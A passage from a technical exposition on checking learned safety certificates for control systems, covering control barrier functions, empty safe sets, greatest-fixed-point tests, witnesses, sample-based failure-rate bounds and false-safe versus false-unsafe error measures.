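In a continuous system, the test has to cover infinitely many states. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, do this with a function W that is linear on each piece of the state space. With two state variables the pieces are triangles, and recorded states form their corners. The safe set contains the states where W(x) ≤ 0. At each corner x of triangle i, some recorded input must lead to a next state x′ with

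W(x′) − γᵢW(x) + bLcᵢ < 0.

Here γᵢ is a nonnegative number the method chooses for each triangle. If W(x) ≤ 0, the inequality implies that W(x′) is below zero, so the next state is in the set. The term bLcᵢ extends this from the corners to the whole triangle. It is the product of a bound b on the slope of W, a Lipschitz constant L of the system and the width cᵢ of the triangle. Checking finitely many corners therefore proves soundness everywhere, provided L is correct.

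The extra term also excludes some sound sets. If the system can move from some boundary point only to other boundary points, the first two terms are both zero there and the inequality fails. The method can therefore find only sets where the system can move from every boundary point into the interior.

### Usefulness

The empty set passes the soundness test because it has no states to check, so the reviewer should also list the required start states and check that the set contains them. When the car's only required start state is 2, only the empty set fails this check. If 4 were also required, {1,2,3} would fail too, so checking only that a set is nonempty is not enough.

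The method of Strong and colleagues shows how an empty certificate can come out of a correct proof. It works in two phases:

1. It allows violations of the inequality at the corners and reduces them until none remain. W is then a valid certificate.
2. It keeps the inequality as a strict requirement and lowers the positive values of W, which tends to enlarge the safe set.

Strong and colleagues note that the safe set can still be empty if W is positive everywhere. For example, W could equal 1 at every state. Its slope is then zero, so b can be zero, and with γᵢ = 2 the left-hand side is 1 − 2 = −1. Every inequality holds but no state is in the safe set, which is another form of the spurious fixed point.

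The second phase can move the method away from this solution, but it guarantees only a local optimum, so the starting values matter. Strong and colleagues begin with a negative W at every corner whose recorded next state stays in the allowed region, which favours a large set.

One test had two state variables and one input, with 21 inputs recorded at each of 441 states. The method found a valid certificate at the 10th iteration and enlarged the set over the next 13. The final set was close in size to the largest control invariant set, computed separately using a model. This comparison is much better evidence that the method is useful than the proof of validity, because an empty set would also be valid.

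Empty sets occur in practice. *VertexCBF* (2026) compares several methods of training neural safety functions, one of which predicted an empty safe set for both a vertical drone and a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole).

### Size

A set can pass both tests and still leave out safe states. To find them, the reviewer can search among the allowed states outside S:

1. Let Y be all the allowed states outside S.
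2. Remove from Y every state that has no action leading into S or Y.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

For S = {1,2,3}, Y starts as {4,5,6,7}. State 7 drops out because it leads to the wall, and then 6 drops out because it depends on 7. States 4 and 5 remain because each leads to the other, so {1,2,3} is not the greatest fixed point. For S = {1,2,3,4,5}, Y starts as {6,7} and ends empty.

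If S is sound, S ∪ Y is exactly the kernel when the search ends. Every remaining state has an action that leads into S ∪ Y, so this union is control invariant. The search also never removes a kernel state, because each one has an action that leads to another kernel state. For sets, the search takes about as much computation as shrinking K without removing any state in S.

Baldan and colleagues extend the idea to functions that give each state a value between 0 and 1. To check whether a fixed point of an equation's update is the greatest, they look for a nonempty set of states whose values could all rise by the same small amount, with each rise justified by the others. They call this potential for increase "wiggle room". The fixed point is the greatest if and only if no such set exists. The idea saves more work here because the search runs over finitely many states instead of infinitely many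 possible value functions.

The waiting robot in the section on chance is a simple case. Its highest survival probability W satisfies W = max(W, 0.4), where the W on the right is the probability of surviving if it waits and 0.4 is the probability if it tries to get home. At the solution W = 0.4, raising W by 0.1 also raises the right-hand side by 0.1, so 0.4 is not the greatest solution. W can keep rising in this way until it reaches 1, the highest possible probability.

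The same method, with the order reversed, tests whether a solution is the least. Let V be the highest probability of getting home, which satisfies V = max(V, 0.4). At V = 1, lowering V also lowers the right-hand side, so 1 is not the least solution. At V = 0.4, the right-hand side stays at 0.4 however far V is lowered, so 0.4 is the least solution.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The number of states is finite.
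- The values come from a complete MV-chain, which is a complete, totally ordered range with a capped addition and a complement. The interval from 0 to 1 qualifies, and so does the pair {0,1}.
- The update is non-expansive. For any functions a and b, the largest amount by which f(b) exceeds f(a) at any state is at most the largest amount by which b exceeds a.

For plain sets, the last condition requires only that the update be monotone, but for graded values it requires more. For example, the update f(x) = x² on a single state is monotone and has the fixed points 0 and 1. Raising x from 0 to a small δ raises the update by only δ², which is less than δ, so the test would detect no room for increase and wrongly accept 0 as the greatest fixed point. The update is not non-expansive, since raising x by 0.1, from 0.9 to 1, raises x² by 0.19.

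Minimums, maximums, averages and their combinations are all non-expansive, so the theorem covers most safety equations on a finite grid. *A Monoidal View on Fixpoint Checks* (Baldan, Eggert and colleagues, 2023) describes UDEfix, a tool that automatically runs the test on an update the user builds from these parts.

A trained network rarely satisfies its equation exactly, so the theorem usually does not apply. For a safety critic, it is simpler to turn the output into a set, test that set for soundness, and search for excluded states as described above.

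Baldan and colleagues also give a rule for a candidate S that is too large to be a fixed point, with F(S) ⊆ S. If the search finds no room for increase, S contains the greatest fixed point. The rule applies to the last candidate, {1,2,3,4,5,6}, because F removes 6 and adds nothing. The search starts with Y = {7} and ends with the empty set, so the candidate contains every safe state. A nonempty result for this kind of candidate would generally be inconclusive.

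### Bounds and witnesses

Often nobody can compute the kernel, but a reviewer can enclose it. A set that passes the soundness test lies inside the kernel, and every set in an exact shrinking sequence contains it. In the example,

{1,2,3} ⊆ kernel ⊆ {1,2,3,4,5,6}.

States 1 to 3 are therefore safe, 7 is doomed, and 4, 5 and 6 are undecided. The inner set has three states and the kernel has at most six, so the inner set contains at least half of the kernel. (The true share is three fifths.)

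Further iteration may not close the gap. One more round of shrinking removes 6, but growing {1,2,3} adds nothing because it is already a fixed point. Adding 4 and 5 requires the search for mutual support, just as interval iteration must handle end components before its bounds can meet.

The outer set must be computed exactly or with errors that can only enlarge it. A learned set, such as Wang and Zhang's, can leave out safe states, so it is not necessarily an outer bound.

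The reviewer can ask for evidence that a single state is safe or that it is unsafe. For a fixed policy, Kori and colleagues use an invariant to show that a state is safe and a finite chain of steps to a failure to show that it is unsafe. They call these positive and negative witnesses, and both have counterparts for other operators.

For the operator D, which computes the doomed states, a positive witness for a safe state is a control invariant set containing it. For state 4, the set {4,5} is enough. A negative witness is a round by which the state has appeared among the doomed states. For state 6, this is round three. Anyone with a correct model can check either witness without trusting the program that found it.

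Every state in a finite system has one of these witnesses, but a doomed state in an infinite system may have neither. For example, the first section described a state with a corridor of every finite length. That state is doomed, so no control invariant set contains it, but it does not appear in any finite round. Kori and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the operator preserves the limits of increasing sequences.

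For a fixed policy that starts at 2 and goes from 3 to 2, property directed reachability can run like this:

1. It keeps a growing list of sets. Each later set contains the starting state and everything reachable in one step from the set before. The list begins with ∅ and {2}, and the algorithm appends the set of all states as a first guess for what comes next.
2. That guess contains the wall, so the algorithm checks whether the wall is reachable in one step from {2}. It is not, so the algorithm replaces the guess with a smaller set that excludes the wall, such as {1,2,3,4,5}.
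3. It appends the set of all states again. No step from {1,2,3,4,5} reaches the wall, so the same smaller set works again.
4. Two neighbouring sets in the list are now equal, so no step leaves {1,2,3,4,5}. The set is an invariant, and the policy is safe.

If the policy started at 6, tracing backwards from the wall at 8 would reach 7 and then 6, which gives the crash 6 → 7 → 8. A failed attempt to trace a crash makes the sets more precise, and the sets show which possible crashes are still worth tracing.

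### Guarantees from sampled trajectories

Without a model, a reviewer may have only recorded runs. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, prove a guarantee for this case. They use the scenario approach, a theory of how well a decision fitted to random samples holds for new ones. They draw N starting states at random, record a trajectory of T steps from each, and train a function V on the trajectories. V must be at most zero at the starting states, be positive at the failures, and rise too slowly along a trajectory to reach the failure level within T steps.

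The guarantee depends on a compression set, a subset of the trajectories from which the algorithm would have learned the same certificate. If this subset is small, the other trajectories serve almost as a separate test set. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new trajectory violates the property is at most ε. This bound grows with the size of the compression set and is never less than that set's share of the data. The theorem doesn't require a model or a Lipschitz constant.

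The experiments used 1,000 trajectories and β = 0.00001. The table gives averages over five repetitions. The direct check counts failures among the recorded trajectories and does not produce a certificate.

| System | Bound for the certificate | Bound from the direct check | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, safe | 5.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Two state variables, some starts unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

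The direct check's 1.8% bound is the failure rate ε at which the probability of 1,000 runs without a failure, (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, equals β/N, or one in a hundred million. Dividing β by N keeps the bound valid however many failures the sample contains. The direct check took 7 seconds and the safety certificate took more than two hours, so a reviewer who needs only a failure rate has little reason to train a certificate.

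Having more state variables does not in itself weaken the bound. On a system with eight variables, Rickard and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.9% with less than a second of training, probably because the system's trajectories are easy to separate from the failures.

The second row of the table shows why such a certificate is weaker than a proof. About one trajectory in 90 enters the unsafe region, so no safety proof could cover every starting state, yet the method still produces a function that separates the starting states from the failures. It does so by discarding trajectories that the function does not fit, which enlarges the compression set and raises the bound.

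A sample can also miss rare starting states. Suppose the car in the eight-state example starts at 2 with probability 99.9% and at 6 with probability 0.1%. A sample of 1,000 starts then has a 37% chance of not including 6. A bound of 1.8% on the failure rate would be correct, but the car would crash every time it started at 6. If a new controller brought the car to 6 more often, the bound would no longer apply, because it assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the old ones.

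The two-variable tests also covered only 100 steps, so a crash at step 101 would not count as a violation. An inequality such as S ⊆ F(S), proved for every state, has no such limit and does not depend on how often the system visits each state.

Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Nejati and colleagues, which gives a stronger guarantee. With a chosen confidence, the earlier guarantee covers every trajectory rather than all but a fraction ε. For a motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and known Lipschitz constants to reach 99% confidence. At the same confidence, Rickard and colleagues could bound the failure rate at 1% from 1,000 trajectories. On a system with four variables, the earlier method gave no useful confidence. The stronger guarantee is therefore worth the extra data and assumptions mainly in small systems where a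 single failure is unacceptable.

### False-safe and false-unsafe rates

If the true safe set is available, or simulation can stand in for it, the reviewer can measure errors directly. False-safe errors are permissive, and false-unsafe errors are conservative. The terms "false-safe" and "false-unsafe" are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meaning depends on whether "positive" means safe or unsafe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) calls an unsafe state classified as safe a false negative, and a few sentences later calls the same error a false positive.

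Many papers report a single overlap score instead, as in the Dubins-car comparison. The table applies these measures to the seven allowed states of the example.

| Candidate | Share of the set that is doomed | Share of doomed states called safe | Share of safe states called unsafe | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Undefined | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| {1,2,3} | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
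| {1,2,3,4,5,6} | 17% | 50% | 0% | 83% |

The unsound set {1,2,3,4,5,6} scores much higher on overlap than the sound set {1,2,3}. As *VertexCBF* points out, overlap penalises a set both for being too large and for being too small, so it should only supplement measures that separate the two errors.

A high overlap does not remove the problem. Suppose a test has 9,000 safe states and 1,000 doomed ones. A set that omits 300 safe states and includes no doomed ones has an overlap of 96.7%. A set that includes every safe state and 200 doomed ones scores higher, at 97.8%, although it accepts a fifth of the doomed states.

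Papers also use different denominators for the false-safe rate, as the second and third columns show. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) divides by the number of states called safe, so the rate is undefined for an empty set. The paper excludes training runs with an empty set from the average rate, but counts them as zero in a separate measure of safe volume. Without that second measure, a method that often collapsed to an empty set could appear very safe.

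The same paper tests states by simulating the learned function's own policy, which makes the false-unsafe rate hard to interpret. A poor policy crashes from many states where a better one could avoid crashing, and the test counts rejecting these states as correct. A low false-unsafe rate therefore does not show that the set is close to the largest safe set. A crash from a state inside the set is also ambiguous, because either the set or the policy may be wrong.

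Wang and colleagues report both rates against a computed safe set for their case studies. They separately measure how often a filter based on each set keeps the system safe and how much of the task it completes. Measuring the sets and the filters separately helps distinguish a bad set from a bad controller.

The result also depends on where the reviewer samples. A filter that intervenes only at the last moment lets the system run up to the edge of the safe set, so errors near the edge matter more than their share of the volume suggests. Lee and colleagues find boundary states for training by repeatedly halving the distance between a state rated safe and one rated unsafe. A reviewer can use the same search to choose test states.

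A test at the boundary gives only statistical evidence, even if it finds no unsafe states. If 3,000 independently drawn states that the certificate classifies as safe all turn out to be safe, the false-safe rate under that sampling scheme is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports a similar check. Simulations along the boundary of an estimated safe region found no unsafe states, including when they were repeated with the model's parameters varied by 5%. The paper adds that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.
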